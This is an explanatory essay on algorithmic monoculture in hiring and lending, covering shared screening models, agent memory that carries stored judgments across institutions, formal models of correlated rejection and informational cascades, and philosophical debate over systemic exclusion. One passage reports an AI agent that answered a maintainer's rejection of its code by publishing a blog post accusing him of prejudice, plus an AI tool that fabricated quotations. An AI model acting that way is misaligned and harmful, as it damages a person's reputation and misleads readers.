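# Correlated judgments about people when many AI deployments share a model and a memory

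## How one judgment about a person can reach many institutions

When someone applies for work at several large companies, the same AI model may read every application. This can happen without the companies agreeing to it or even knowing about it, because each buys screening software from a vendor, and different vendors may build on the same developer's model. The software scores each résumé against a job description and recommends some applicants for interview. At companies that receive thousands of applications for a post, recruiters rarely read the rest. Someone who applies to ten companies may therefore get the same assessment from all of them, while expecting each to judge the application separately.

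Each company in this example runs a *deployed copy*, an instance of a model that one institution uses and that has the same weights as the other copies. (Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine a model's output for a given input.) Outsiders can't easily count how many institutions share a model, but the suppliers are few. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) report in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that over 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue, as of May 2023. In British finance, the three largest outside suppliers made up 44% of all the model providers that firms reported and 33% of the data providers, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). That survey covered AI use in general, not just judging customers.

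Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define *algorithmic monoculture* as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, and mention the common worry that some applicants will be "locked out of the market". Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the term to include similar algorithms, and this broader meaning has remained in use. Under *polyculture*, decision-makers rely on different algorithms.

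In the literature, *outcome homogenization* means that the same person gets the same result from different decision-makers more often than they would if the decisions were independent. *Systemic rejection* is the extreme case, in which every decision-maker a person approached (or, in a laboratory, every model tested) rejects them. *Systemic exclusion* is the wider harm of losing access to a whole kind of opportunity, such as work or credit, through repeated rejection. Systemic rejection doesn't always lead to systemic exclusion. For example, an applicant rejected by all ten employers they approached may still get a job from an eleventh.

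So far no information about the applicant has passed from one company to another, but memory can change that. A language model on its own starts each session from the same state. Developers increasingly use models to build agents, which are programs that use tools and work through a task in many steps, and give them *persistent memory*, which is information that an AI system keeps after a session ends and reads in later ones. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that carries one case across many sessions and operators. A recruiting agent could keep notes on candidates in the same way. A *shared record* is data about a person that more than one institution's system can read.

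### Four routes to the same answer

The simplest way is for institutions to use models with identical weights. If two employers give their copies of a model the same résumé and job criteria, and the software adds no randomness, the copies must return the same score. Some clients of pymetrics, a hiring vendor whose records Bommasani and colleagues obtained for the 2026 study, shared a model in this way.

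Chat-style language models give less consistent answers, because they usually pick their words with some randomness and are sensitive to small differences in the input. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI résumé screening, had models rescore identical résumés and measured the spread of the scores as a share of their average. The spread was near 0% for some models and reached 29.5% for the least consistent one, on a deliberately underqualified résumé. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) found that open language models' screening decisions were unstable even when the candidate's qualifications stayed the same and only features like wording, structure and polish changed. So an applicant who rewrites the résumé for each employer may get different answers from identical copies of a model.

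Different models can also agree because they share training data or a foundation model, which is a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Bommasani and colleagues proposed this "component-sharing hypothesis" in a 2022 paper, and their experiments supported it for training data but gave mixed results for foundation models. Models with shared origins can still disagree. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a framework for résumé screening, had three OpenAI language models judge the same résumés, and their final verdicts differed on 39% of them.

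A shared record can carry information about a person from one institution to another. An old example is a credit file that many lenders consult. In a newer one, Pymetrics stored measurements of how each applicant played its assessment games and reused them for 330 days if the same person applied to another client, so one poor performance could count at several employers for most of a year. Agent memory could add notes and conclusions to such records, though for now this is mostly a possibility. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) sort agent memory by who may write to it (one agent, one organization, or a community of agents with no common owner) and observe that almost all of it is still private or organizational. Their community system, Cairn, collects ratings of data sources, tools and other agents. It does not rate people, but could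 do so with little change to its design.

The remaining route is published text, which a model may find by searching the web or absorb in later training. In February 2026 an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected the change, and the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh asked what would happen when a personnel department had ChatGPT review his next job application and ChatGPT found the post. Nobody has shown that any employer's system did this. But the public record did get worse when the news site Ars Technica ran an article on the affair containing quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. Ars Technica then took the article down and admitted the fabrication, as Shambaugh recounts in a follow-up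 post.

These routes call for different remedies. Copies with identical weights, or models with shared components, can reach the same verdict at institutions that have never communicated about the applicant. *Memory isolation*, meaning rules or separate stores that keep one user's or institution's memory out of another's work, can block a shared record but doesn't prevent that kind of agreement. Switching to a different model may prevent agreement that comes from the weights, but the new model can still repeat the old verdict if it reads it in a file.

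### Stored facts and stored judgments

A shared record can hold both statements of fact and judgments about a person. "Left a job after seven months in 2024" is a statement of fact. It may be false, but someone can check it against a payslip. "Unlikely to stay, 5.5 out of 10" is a *stored judgment*, a conclusion about a person (a score, label or inference) that a system keeps in memory, as distinct from the facts behind it.

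Chard and colleagues draw the same distinction between raw traces of what happened and judgments drawn from them. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) treat collected, inferred and remembered information as separate states because each raises different questions about provenance and accuracy. In its guidance *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, advises organizations to mark AI outputs of this kind in their records as statistically informed guesses, so that nobody mistakes them for facts about the person.

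The marking matters most once a judgment leaves the institution that made it. A score of 5.5 applies to one job description, one model, one set of instructions and one day, but a bare number in a file records none of these. This affects *contestability*, a person's practical ability to learn of a judgment, see its basis, dispute it and have it corrected wherever institutions used it. An applicant can contest a wrong employment date with a document, but to contest "unlikely to stay", they have to find out which facts the model used, what it inferred from them, and who has read the result since.

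A judgment produced by chance can also persist once it is stored. In early 2026 the campaign group Privacy International tested Talenteria, a recruitment platform that uses OpenAI models, by sending identical CVs to identical listings for a legal officer. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports scores from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. The testers then set a rejection threshold of 6, and two of these candidates had scores below it. In its reply, Talenteria (2026) acknowledges some variability and points out that qualified human reviewers also sometimes weigh the same CV differently. The company has since moved to a newer model and now lets recruiters override the score.

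Erratic scoring is a defect. For the candidate who drew the 5.5 it is also a second chance, because a fresh run at the next employer might come out at 7. Suppose a candidate like this has a 20% chance of falling below the threshold on any one run. Two employers that each run the model afresh will both reject the candidate 4% of the time. If the second employer's system simply adopts the verdict that the first one stored, both reject 20% of the time. The memory turns one low draw into a standing opinion. (A lucky high draw would stick just as well.)

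A judgment can spread without anyone intending to copy it. Ding and colleagues point out that a summary written months earlier can override fresh evidence because the memory system retrieves it more strongly. Rejection also tends to prevent the collection of evidence that might overturn it. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that used shared ratings to choose which other agents to work with. When agents chose at random or merely favoured higher-rated partners, the ratings identified persistent liars almost perfectly, with F1 scores (a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 1) of 1.00 and 0.94. When agents refused to deal with anyone below a set rating, the F1 score fell to 0.07 because new observations stopped coming in. The same mechanism plausibly applies to hiring, though job applicants are very different from simulated software agents. An employer that never hires low-scored people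 never finds out which of the low scores were wrong. Reducing the weight of old ratings offers some protection. Cairn halves a rating's weight every three days, so a score drifts back towards neutral without new evidence.

### An illustration: ten employers that each reject 40%

The following numbers are invented to show how much the link between decisions matters. Ten employers each reject 40% of applicants, and everyone applies to all ten.

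If ten employers each reject 40% of applicants and decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the same person is 0.4 to the tenth power, or about 0.01%. If all ten run the same deterministic model on the same application with the same criteria, they reach the same verdict, and 40% of applicants are rejected by every employer.

Copying falls in between. Let each later employer adopt the first employer's verdict with probability *c*, and otherwise decide independently. The first employer rejects an applicant with probability 0.4. Given that rejection, a later employer also rejects if it copies (probability *c*) or if it decides for itself and happens to reject (probability 0.4 × (1 − *c*)). Nine later employers must all do so, which gives

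0.4 × (*c* + 0.4(1 − *c*))⁹

| How the later employers decide | Applicants whom all ten reject | Multiple of the independent rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.01% | 1 |
| Copy half the time (*c* = 0.5) | 1.6% | about 150 |
| Copy nine times in ten (*c* = 0.9) | 23% | about 2,200 |
| One deterministic model for all | 40% | about 3,800 |

Each employer still rejects 40% of its applicants in every row, because copying a verdict that is negative 40% of the time doesn't change the average rejection rate. An auditor who checked each employer's rejection rate separately would see no difference between the first row and the last. The share of applicants accepted by all ten employers also rises, from 0.6% when the employers decide independently to 60% when they share the model.

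The top row is the *independence baseline*, the rate of systemic rejection to expect if each decision-maker kept its own rejection rate but decided independently. It is the product of the individual rejection rates, which need not be equal. Bommasani and colleagues explain it in the 2026 study by comparing how often three firms all reject the same applicant with how often they all reject three randomly chosen applicants who apply to one firm each. The right-hand column follows the measure in the 2022 paper by Bommasani and colleagues, which divides the observed rate by the expected one, so 1 means no excess. Real systems can fall well between the extremes. At pymetrics, 4% of those who applied to ten positions were rejected from all ten, which is still more than chance predicts.

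The example holds rejection rates fixed, which suits a screening stage with a pass mark better than it suits hiring. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that firms with one vacancy each, hiring in turn from a common ranking, do not all reject the same people, because the runner-up at one firm is the top remaining candidate at the next. If the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people end up without work under monoculture as under polyculture, though probably not the same people. The 40% in the bottom row is therefore the share of people who never get past screening, and does not directly measure unemployment. Hedden and Raghavan add that a shared algorithm need not be deterministic, as the Talenteria scores show.

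A rate above the baseline doesn't prove error either, because the baseline treats applicants as interchangeable and they aren't. A 2022 paper by Bommasani and colleagues gives the example of someone who wants to practise law without having passed the bar exam. Every employer can justifiably reject that person, and ten careful human recruiters who never spoke to each other would all do so. Pooled information also has advantages. Chard and colleagues list corroboration of doubtful reports, coverage of parties one has never dealt with, and observations more recent than one's own. If ten lenders learn from a shared record that an applicant has repaid a debt that an old file still lists as outstanding, all ten may change their answers, and their decisions will be better.

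## Formal models of shared evaluators and copied verdicts

The example of ten employers assumed that every pass mark was fixed and left open whether the employers were rejecting the right people. Formal models can address both points. Two such models compare firms that share one evaluator with firms that each use their own. In an older body of theory, each decision-maker sees what earlier ones decided, which makes it the closest formal account of a copied verdict.

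### A better ranking that makes hiring worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan study two firms with one vacancy each. Each candidate has the same true value to both firms, but neither firm knows it. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate but gives every client the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate on its list, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its own list.

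Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions explained below, for any level of human accuracy there is a higher level of algorithmic accuracy at which each firm does better by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Yet at that level, the two hires would be better on average if both firms kept their human evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan liken this to Braess's paradox in traffic theory, where a new road can slow everyone down.

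An example with three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm, shows where the loss comes from. Errors follow the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, which divides a ranking's probability by a constant factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. With a factor of 2 for the human evaluators, the six possible rankings have probabilities in the ratio 8:4:4:2:2:1, and each evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time. With a factor of 2.2, the algorithm does so 60% of the time.

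If both firms use human evaluators, the first hire is worth 71.4 on average and the second 52.7. If both use the algorithm, the first hire is worth 73.9 because the ranking is more accurate, but the second firm has to take the runner-up from the same list, who is worth only 50 on average. The combined value of the two hires therefore falls from 124.1 to 123.9.

A second firm that uses the same algorithmic ranking as the first gets no independent judgment of the candidates. Suppose the algorithm mistakenly ranks the middling candidate first, and the first firm hires that person. The same ranking puts the best candidate second, ahead of the worst, only 69% of the time, because a ranking with one mistake is more likely to contain another. A fresh human ranking would put the best candidate above the worst 76% of the time, even though human evaluators are less accurate overall. Kleinberg and Raghavan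 give the example of a committee with two posts to fill. Under the conditions of their theorem, the committee should make one hire, then meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates from scratch.

The firms adopt the algorithm anyway. This table gives the average value of a firm's hire, before anyone knows which firm will go first.

| The firm uses | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the shared algorithm |
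|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| The shared algorithm | 64.1 | 61.9 |

The bottom figure is larger in both columns, so each firm adopts, and each ends up with 61.9 instead of the 62.1 it would have had if neither adopted. The total is highest when only one firm adopts, because the two rankings are then independent and one is more accurate. That arrangement doesn't last, because the other firm gains by adopting too.

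The theorem needs two conditions. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, the first choice on either list is still better on average than the second choice on the same list, which is why an independent ranking is worth having. The second is that a firm hiring second does better when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking, because more good candidates are left. The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but other standard models don't. Under the Plackett–Luce model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In one case with 15 candidates and a different pattern of errors, a firm does better by using its rival's ranking than an equally accurate independent one.

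The losses in these examples are small. The gap in the table is about 0.2%, and Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) report one of about 4% in another example. They left open how large the loss could be. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that when each firm chooses its ranking in its own interest, the total value of the hires is at least half of what the best set of choices would give. This holds for any number of firms and rankings, whether the rankings are shared or private.

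Their proof compares the self-interested outcome with the best one. It divides the people each firm would hire in the best outcome into those whom earlier firms have already taken in the self-interested outcome and those still available when the firm's turn comes. If the people already taken account for at least half the value of the best outcome, the self-interested total includes that half. Otherwise, more than half the value is still available, and the firms could expect to collect it by switching rankings one at a time. Since no firm gains by switching, they must already be getting at least that much. The proof assumes that no hire has negative value and that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Systematic bias in the rankings weakens the guarantee, and enough bias eliminates it.

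### Many firms and a fixed number of jobs

The gap can be wider when firms hire many people. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which half of all job seekers are highly productive, and two firms together have jobs for half of the job seekers. Each firm's AI agent reads either CVs or reference letters, which are equally informative. When the agents read different sources, 73% of hires are highly productive, compared with 69% when they read the same one. Reading the same source also raises the share of highly productive people among those left without a job, from 27% to 31%.

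Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, extend this to many firms and let applicants choose among offers. All firms want the same qualities, while each applicant ranks the firms in a random order. A firm sees an applicant's true value plus an error. Under monoculture, every firm shares the same error for a given applicant, while under polyculture each firm makes its own. The outcome is a *stable matching*, meaning that no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to their current matches. In this model, a single cutoff score determines the matching. Every firm makes an offer to everyone who scores above the cutoff, applicants accept the offer they like best, and the cutoff is the score that exactly fills the jobs.

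An applicant therefore gets a job under monoculture if their one score clears the cutoff, and under polyculture if the highest of their many scores does. Any given cutoff is easier to clear with many attempts, so the cutoff has to be higher under polyculture. Because of this adjustment, the same number of people go without work in both cases, as Hedden and Raghavan point out.

Peng and Garg simulate a market in which true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, errors are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, and there are jobs for half the applicants. For a very large market, their formulas give a cutoff of 0.5 under monoculture and about 0.96 under polyculture with 25 firms. These cutoffs give three applicants the following chances.

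| Applicant's true percentile | Any job, shared score | Any job, 25 separate scores | First-choice job, shared score | First-choice job, 25 separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40th | 40% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| 60th | 60% | 98% | 60% | 14% |
| 90th | 90% | nearly 100% | 90% | 44% |

With separate scores, the firms' average hire is at about the 75th percentile, compared with the 67th with a shared score. The 75th is the highest possible average when the firms hire half of everyone. Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, firms under polyculture come to hire only the best applicants, even if each firm's own evaluation is much noisier than the shared algorithm.

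The comparison is less clear for applicants. Anyone who gets a job under monoculture gets their first choice, because a score that clears one firm's cutoff clears them all. An applicant at the 90th percentile has to weigh a 10% risk of no job against a much better chance of the job they want. An applicant at the 40th should prefer monoculture, because they can only get a job if they are scored too high by mistake. Extra applications help under polyculture because each one gets a new score, but they don't change the chance of getting a job under monoculture. That favours monoculture if richer applicants can afford to apply to more places.

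Separate scores have an advantage only if very large errors are rare and firms' errors are independent. In a follow-up paper, *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2024) show that when very large errors are common enough, independent evaluation by many firms selects people at random, because an applicant's highest score then mostly reflects one lucky error. Hedden and Raghavan find independence implausible, since hiring managers share biases (they tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with non-native accents) and algorithms often learn from overlapping data. They add that a single algorithm combining many independent ones could recover the benefit. The more firms' errors overlap, the closer a supposed polyculture's results come to those in the shared-score columns of the table.

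The fixed number of jobs is also an assumption, and it fits some decisions badly. A lender with enough capital can approve everyone above its cutoff. It has no quota that would force the cutoff down, so a shared error can leave more people without credit. Even in hiring, the cutoff may not adjust smoothly. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) examines the congestion that follows when every firm interviews the same top-scoring applicants, each of whom can take only one job. If firms waste interviews this way, some vacancies may stay empty, leaving more people out of work.

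### When each institution can see earlier verdicts

In both of these models, firms judge applicants without using one another's verdicts as evidence. Two 1992 papers, Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that when people decide in turn and do treat earlier decisions as evidence, they can have good reason to ignore their own evidence and do what others did. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an *informational cascade*. One of their examples is a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper.

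The standard example is easy to apply to institutions judging a person. An applicant is equally likely to be suitable or unsuitable. Each institution has a private signal that is right two times in three, and the signals are independent given the applicant's true suitability. Each institution sees the earlier verdicts but not the signals behind them, and tosses a coin if its evidence is evenly balanced.

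Suppose the applicant is suitable. The first institution follows its signal, so the second can infer that signal from the verdict. If the second institution's own signal agrees, it gives the same verdict. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and the institution tosses a coin. That gives three possible results after two decisions:

- Both accept: (2/3 × 2/3) + (2/3 × 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9
- Both reject: (1/3 × 1/3) + (1/3 × 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9
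- They disagree: 2/9

After two rejections, the third institution rejects even if its own signal is favourable. The probability of two rejections is 2/9 if the applicant is suitable and 5/9 if not. The probability of a favourable signal is 2/3 if the applicant is suitable and 1/3 if not. Multiplying these gives odds of 4 to 5, or a 44% chance that the applicant is suitable, so rejecting is more likely to be correct. Because the third institution would have rejected whatever its signal was, its verdict gives the fourth no new information. The fourth is in the same position and rejects too, as does every institution after it. Two acceptances start a cascade of acceptance in the same way.

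If the first two disagree, their signals cancel and the third institution starts afresh. The process repeats until a pair agrees, so the probability that the sequence settles on the wrong verdict is

(2/9) ÷ (2/9 + 5/9) = 2/7, or about 29%.

An institution that used only its own signal would be wrong 33% of the time, so seeing all the earlier verdicts barely helps. If nine institutions followed the majority of their pooled signals, they would be wrong only 14% of the time, and the error rate would keep falling as more joined. Cascades also start early, with a 78% chance that one has begun after two decisions and a 99.95% chance after ten.

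A job search differs from this example because it usually ends with the first acceptance. Bikhchandani and colleagues make the same point about journals, where only a cascade of rejection is possible. With the same numbers, the first two institutions both reject a suitable applicant 2/9 (22%) of the time, and every later institution then rejects the applicant too. If ten institutions decided without seeing one another's verdicts, all ten would reject a suitable applicant about 0.002% of the time. But visible verdicts help institutions screen out unsuitable applicants. At least one of the ten would accept an unsuitable applicant 98% of the time without visible verdicts, and 44% of the time with them.

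Employers can infer earlier rejections without a shared record. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites field experiments in which employers treated a period of unemployment as a sign that others had turned the applicant down. They would learn of a rejection much more directly from a stored judgment by a named institution.

### Copies of one model

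The calculation assumes that each institution has independent evidence, at least until the cascade begins. Identical copies of a deterministic model that read the same file with the same criteria all produce the same signal. When that signal is wrong, which happens a third of the time, every copy is wrong, so the error rate stays at 33% instead of falling to 29%. If copies share an error about some applicants and err independently about others, the rate is between the two figures.

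Sharing the reasons doesn't help identical copies either, because the second copy's signal only repeats the first. In the standard model, institutions that could see one another's signals would eventually reach the right answer. Two independent signals that agree are right 80% of the time in this example, but two copies that agree are still right only 67% of the time. An institution that treats a matching verdict from another copy as confirmation will therefore be overconfident.

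It is hard to make copies of a model give different answers, even on purpose. Ballestero and colleagues asked people and 16 language models open-ended questions, such as naming a city, and rewarded answers that differed from those of another participant of the same kind. Two copies of the same model gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for two people. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, reduced the agreement, but people remained better at avoiding each other's answers. Naming a city is very different from judging an applicant, but the result suggests that instructing copies to think independently isn't enough to produce independent evidence.

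A more accurate evaluator can raise the error rate here too. If the first institution has a slightly better signal than the rest, and the others know it, the second defers to it instead of tossing a coin, and everyone then follows that one signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this first institution a fashion leader. In the example above, a leader who is only marginally better pushes the error rate back up from 29% to almost 33%. A large employer or a well-regarded vendor could have this effect if others could see its verdicts.

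### What can prevent a cascade or end it

A cascade requires that institutions see each other's verdicts but not the signals behind them. If the verdicts are private, each institution relies on its own signal. If the signals are public, evidence keeps accumulating and can overturn an early mistake. More detailed verdicts can also help prevent cascades. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in the 2021 survey that cascades don't form when each decision can vary continuously with the evidence behind it, because later observers can then infer some of that evidence. By this logic, a graded score is safer to pass on than a bare rejection, as long as institutions adjust the score to reflect what they find. Banerjee's model is an exception because, although its choices are continuous, only an exactly right choice earns anything, so copying someone else's choice can still be better than adjusting it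 slightly.

The cascade also lasts forever only if no new information arrives. It rests on the evidence of two institutions at most, however many have followed them, so a fairly weak piece of public information can break it. In the 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of public information when signals are right 75% of the time. Without any, the chance that the thousandth decision-maker is in a correct cascade is 81%. It rises to 86% if an average of one independent signal becomes public over the thousand decisions, and to 98% with an average of ten. For someone with a bad record, a correction can therefore matter even after many rejections, provided that it contains new evidence and later institutions see it.

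Very strong private evidence can have the same effect. *Social Learning with Questions* (2018) describes an earlier proof that any cascade can end if private signals can be arbitrarily strong. It also notes that the group could learn the truth if its members reliably shared the signals themselves. An employer that gives every applicant a work trial might sometimes see a performance good enough to outweigh any number of earlier rejections, but an employer that reads the same two-page résumé as everyone else probably won't.

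The theory assumes that each decision-maker weighs the evidence correctly, but real ones may not. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models by having agents choose and recommend songs they knew only from titles and lyrics. Some agents could see how many earlier agents had recommended each song. Their choices differed from those of agents who saw no counts, on average by about nine times as much as in a similar experiment with people. When the list was also sorted by popularity, the difference was about four times the human one. These comparisons are rough because the human experiment used different songs and a different task. For all 13 models, when lists were sorted, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did. More capable models herded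 less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list was sorted.

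## Is it wrong for the same people to be rejected everywhere?

The formal models measure the value of the people firms hire and each applicant's chance of a job. They don't settle whether someone rejected by every institution has a moral complaint, or against whom. Each employer that turned the person down has only declined to interview one of several thousand applicants, which employers do every day. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) argues that the pattern of rejections can be wrong even if no individual rejection is.

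### One arbitrary rejection, and many

Creel and Hellman imagine an employer who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces, and ask what a rejected applicant could reasonably complain about. The applicant can't say that the choice was unconstrained, because the employer follows a rule, as an algorithm does. A more plausible complaint is that the rule is irrational because it serves the employer's aims badly. But that complaint assumes that employers owe it to applicants to pursue the employers' own interests efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no basis for such a duty. They conclude that an isolated arbitrary rejection wrongs nobody, barring special circumstances such as a broken promise about the criteria. Rejecting people for their race would wrong them even if it were profitable, so its arbitrariness isn't what makes it wrong.

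Machine learning produces arbitrary rules when a model learns accidental patterns in its training data. Suppose the few graduates of Williams College in the data all happened to be poor employees. The model may then reject every later applicant from Williams. If only one employer uses the model, these graduates can apply elsewhere. If most employers use it, or use different models with the same training data, the graduates lose access to much of the job market for a reason that benefits no employer. Creel and Hellman call a system that makes uniform judgments across much of a sector an "algorithmic leviathan".

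Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale is a harm that needs a justification. They see no justification for it when the tool is arbitrary. If the tool is accurate, it helps employers find good workers, but that may not be enough to justify severe exclusion. The justification must be stronger when a person loses a larger share of opportunities or when those opportunities matter more. It is needed even if the tool passes the usual statistical tests of fairness between groups, and even if the tool misjudges only one person, whom they call an "algorithmic Job" after the biblical figure.

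They list theories that would support the premise that broad exclusion is morally bad, including Rawls's concern for the least well-off and Anderson's objection to social hierarchy, but they don't defend the premise in detail. Under these theories, it is bad for people to have too few opportunities, whatever the cause. The argument against shared algorithms therefore also depends on a factual claim, that sharing leaves more people with too few opportunities or makes some people even worse off.

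### Reasonable objections and bottlenecks

In the seminar *Ethics of Algorithmic Monoculture and Systemic Exclusion*, Creel (2025) asked whether it is unfair for an algorithm's quirks to consistently exclude a few people, and whether the unfairness depends on a link with bias. In an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel answers using the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. On this theory, an arrangement is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles that permit it. Creel argues that the people a monoculture excludes could reasonably reject it if a feasible, low-cost alternative would reduce systemic exclusion and not just move it to other people. Their complaint doesn't depend on belonging to a disadvantaged group.

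The argument depends on such an alternative existing. Creel favours having each firm add some randomness to its screening. Creel and Hellman give an example in which employers would lose nothing by doing this. Of 1,000 applicants, ten are qualified. One model finds all of them except Alice, and another finds all except Juan. The models are equally accurate, so an employer has no reason to prefer either, but if every employer uses the first, Alice never gets an interview.

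*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023), which Creel co-wrote, starts from the range of lives open to people. It uses the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a *bottleneck*, a narrow place through which people must pass to reach many opportunities. Its main illustration, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a society that gives all its wealth and esteem to warriors and selects them by a contest at age sixteen. Warriors' children have better food and training, so the contest is unfair to others. Even if all children had equal training from birth, a child with a gift for scholarship or crafts would still have no route to a good life.

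A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities (*pervasiveness*) and if people who fail to get through it are almost completely barred from those opportunities (*strictness*). It is legitimate if using it to allocate the opportunity is well justified. Jain and colleagues argue that severity can be a reason to act even when a bottleneck is legitimate. One employer whose software rejects people with gaps in their work history creates a minor obstacle. If all employers use such software, people who stopped work to care for a child may be unable to find a job, and no single employer can see this from its own records.

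Jain and colleagues don't think using different algorithms is valuable in itself. They imagine a rich society where one algorithm scores everyone, the top 99% get good lives and a choice of meaningful work, and the algorithm changes each year so that a different 1% miss out. This society has a complete monoculture, but many kinds of people have repeated chances at what they value, which is the only kind of pluralism Jain and colleagues consider essential. A hundred different algorithms that all favour the same small group would be no better than a single algorithm that favours that group.

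### Three candidates and two firms

Hedden and Raghavan dispute the factual claim that monoculture excludes more people, and they disagree with Creel about what counts as exclusion. Creel's manuscript treats applicants as having had a chance only if the algorithm passes their application to a human. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the championship when the season began. They accept that passing the screening can give an applicant confidence or interview practice, but they think it usually has little value without a job. They therefore count the people hired, and if the number of jobs is fixed, that count is the same with or without monoculture.

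Any given person may still seem safer under polyculture, because several algorithms would have to reject them instead of one. Hedden and Raghavan test this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that each hire one person. Firm 1 chooses first, and every ranking of the candidates is equally likely.

If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible orders. C misses out in the two that put C last, or one third of them.

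If each firm has its own ranking, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs, and C misses out in two sets of cases:

- Firm 1 ranks A first (2 of its 6 rankings) and Firm 2 ranks B above C (3 of its 6), which makes 6 pairs.
- Firm 1 ranks B first (2 of 6) and Firm 2 ranks A above C (3 of 6), which makes another 6 pairs.

Together these are 12 of 36, again one third. With a shared list, C misses out only by coming last, but with separate lists C can also miss out by coming second on both. If 90 firms each had a different favourite among 100 candidates, someone ranked second by all 90 algorithms could still get no job.

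The example refutes the intuition, but its rankings contain no information about the candidates, so hiring is random under both systems. When rankings are informative, the choice of system changes individuals' risks, as Peng and Garg showed with calculations for applicants at different percentiles.

Hedden and Raghavan make a similar argument about groups, such as people of one race or sex. They argue that the risk of bias against a group depends on what is known about the algorithms, even though it may seem less likely that many algorithms are all biased against the group than that one is. In a small invented example, six applicants belong to three groups of two, and four firms hire one person each, in turn. An algorithm has an extreme bias if it ranks both members of some group at the bottom. The table gives the chance that both members of any one group go without a job.

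| What is known about the algorithms | One shared ranking | Four separate rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all rankings equally likely) | 20% | 20% |
| Each has an extreme bias against a randomly chosen group | 100% | 29% |
| None has an extreme bias | 0% | 18% |

Polyculture is much safer in the second row and riskier in the third, where several moderately low rankings can combine to leave a group without jobs. Hedden and Raghavan don't think any of these assumptions is clearly the most realistic. But the second row assumes that biases differ from one algorithm to the next. If all four algorithms have an extreme bias against the same group, that group gets no jobs under either system. Prejudices common in a society, such as the one against non-native accents, could produce this result. A monoculture has the advantage that an auditor has only one ranking to examine, whereas under polyculture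 a group's exclusion may result from several algorithms and the order in which firms hire.

### Chances and outcomes

Polyculture might be fairer even if just as many people miss out, because it gives more people a chance beforehand. A deterministic shared ranking makes each person's chance either 0 or 1. The philosopher John Broome holds that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it, and that when claims are unequal, chances should be proportional to them.

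Hedden and Raghavan point out that a shared algorithm can include randomness, while separate deterministic algorithms also give chances of 0% or 100% once the order of hiring is settled. They also doubt Broome's view about unequal claims. If one candidate is better qualified, fairness may require hiring that person. Even if Broome is right, intermediate chances aren't always fairer. Suppose two candidates' merits entitle them to chances of 90% and 10%. A system that gives them 100% and 0% is closer to those chances than one that gives them 50% each.

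This reply is strongest when one candidate is clearly better. It doesn't work for Alice and Juan, who are equally qualified. If they compete for one job, each should ideally have a 50% chance, and a rule that always chooses Juan is as far from that as possible. Large applicant pools probably contain many near-ties, especially around a pass mark, and Creel's objection is most persuasive in those cases.

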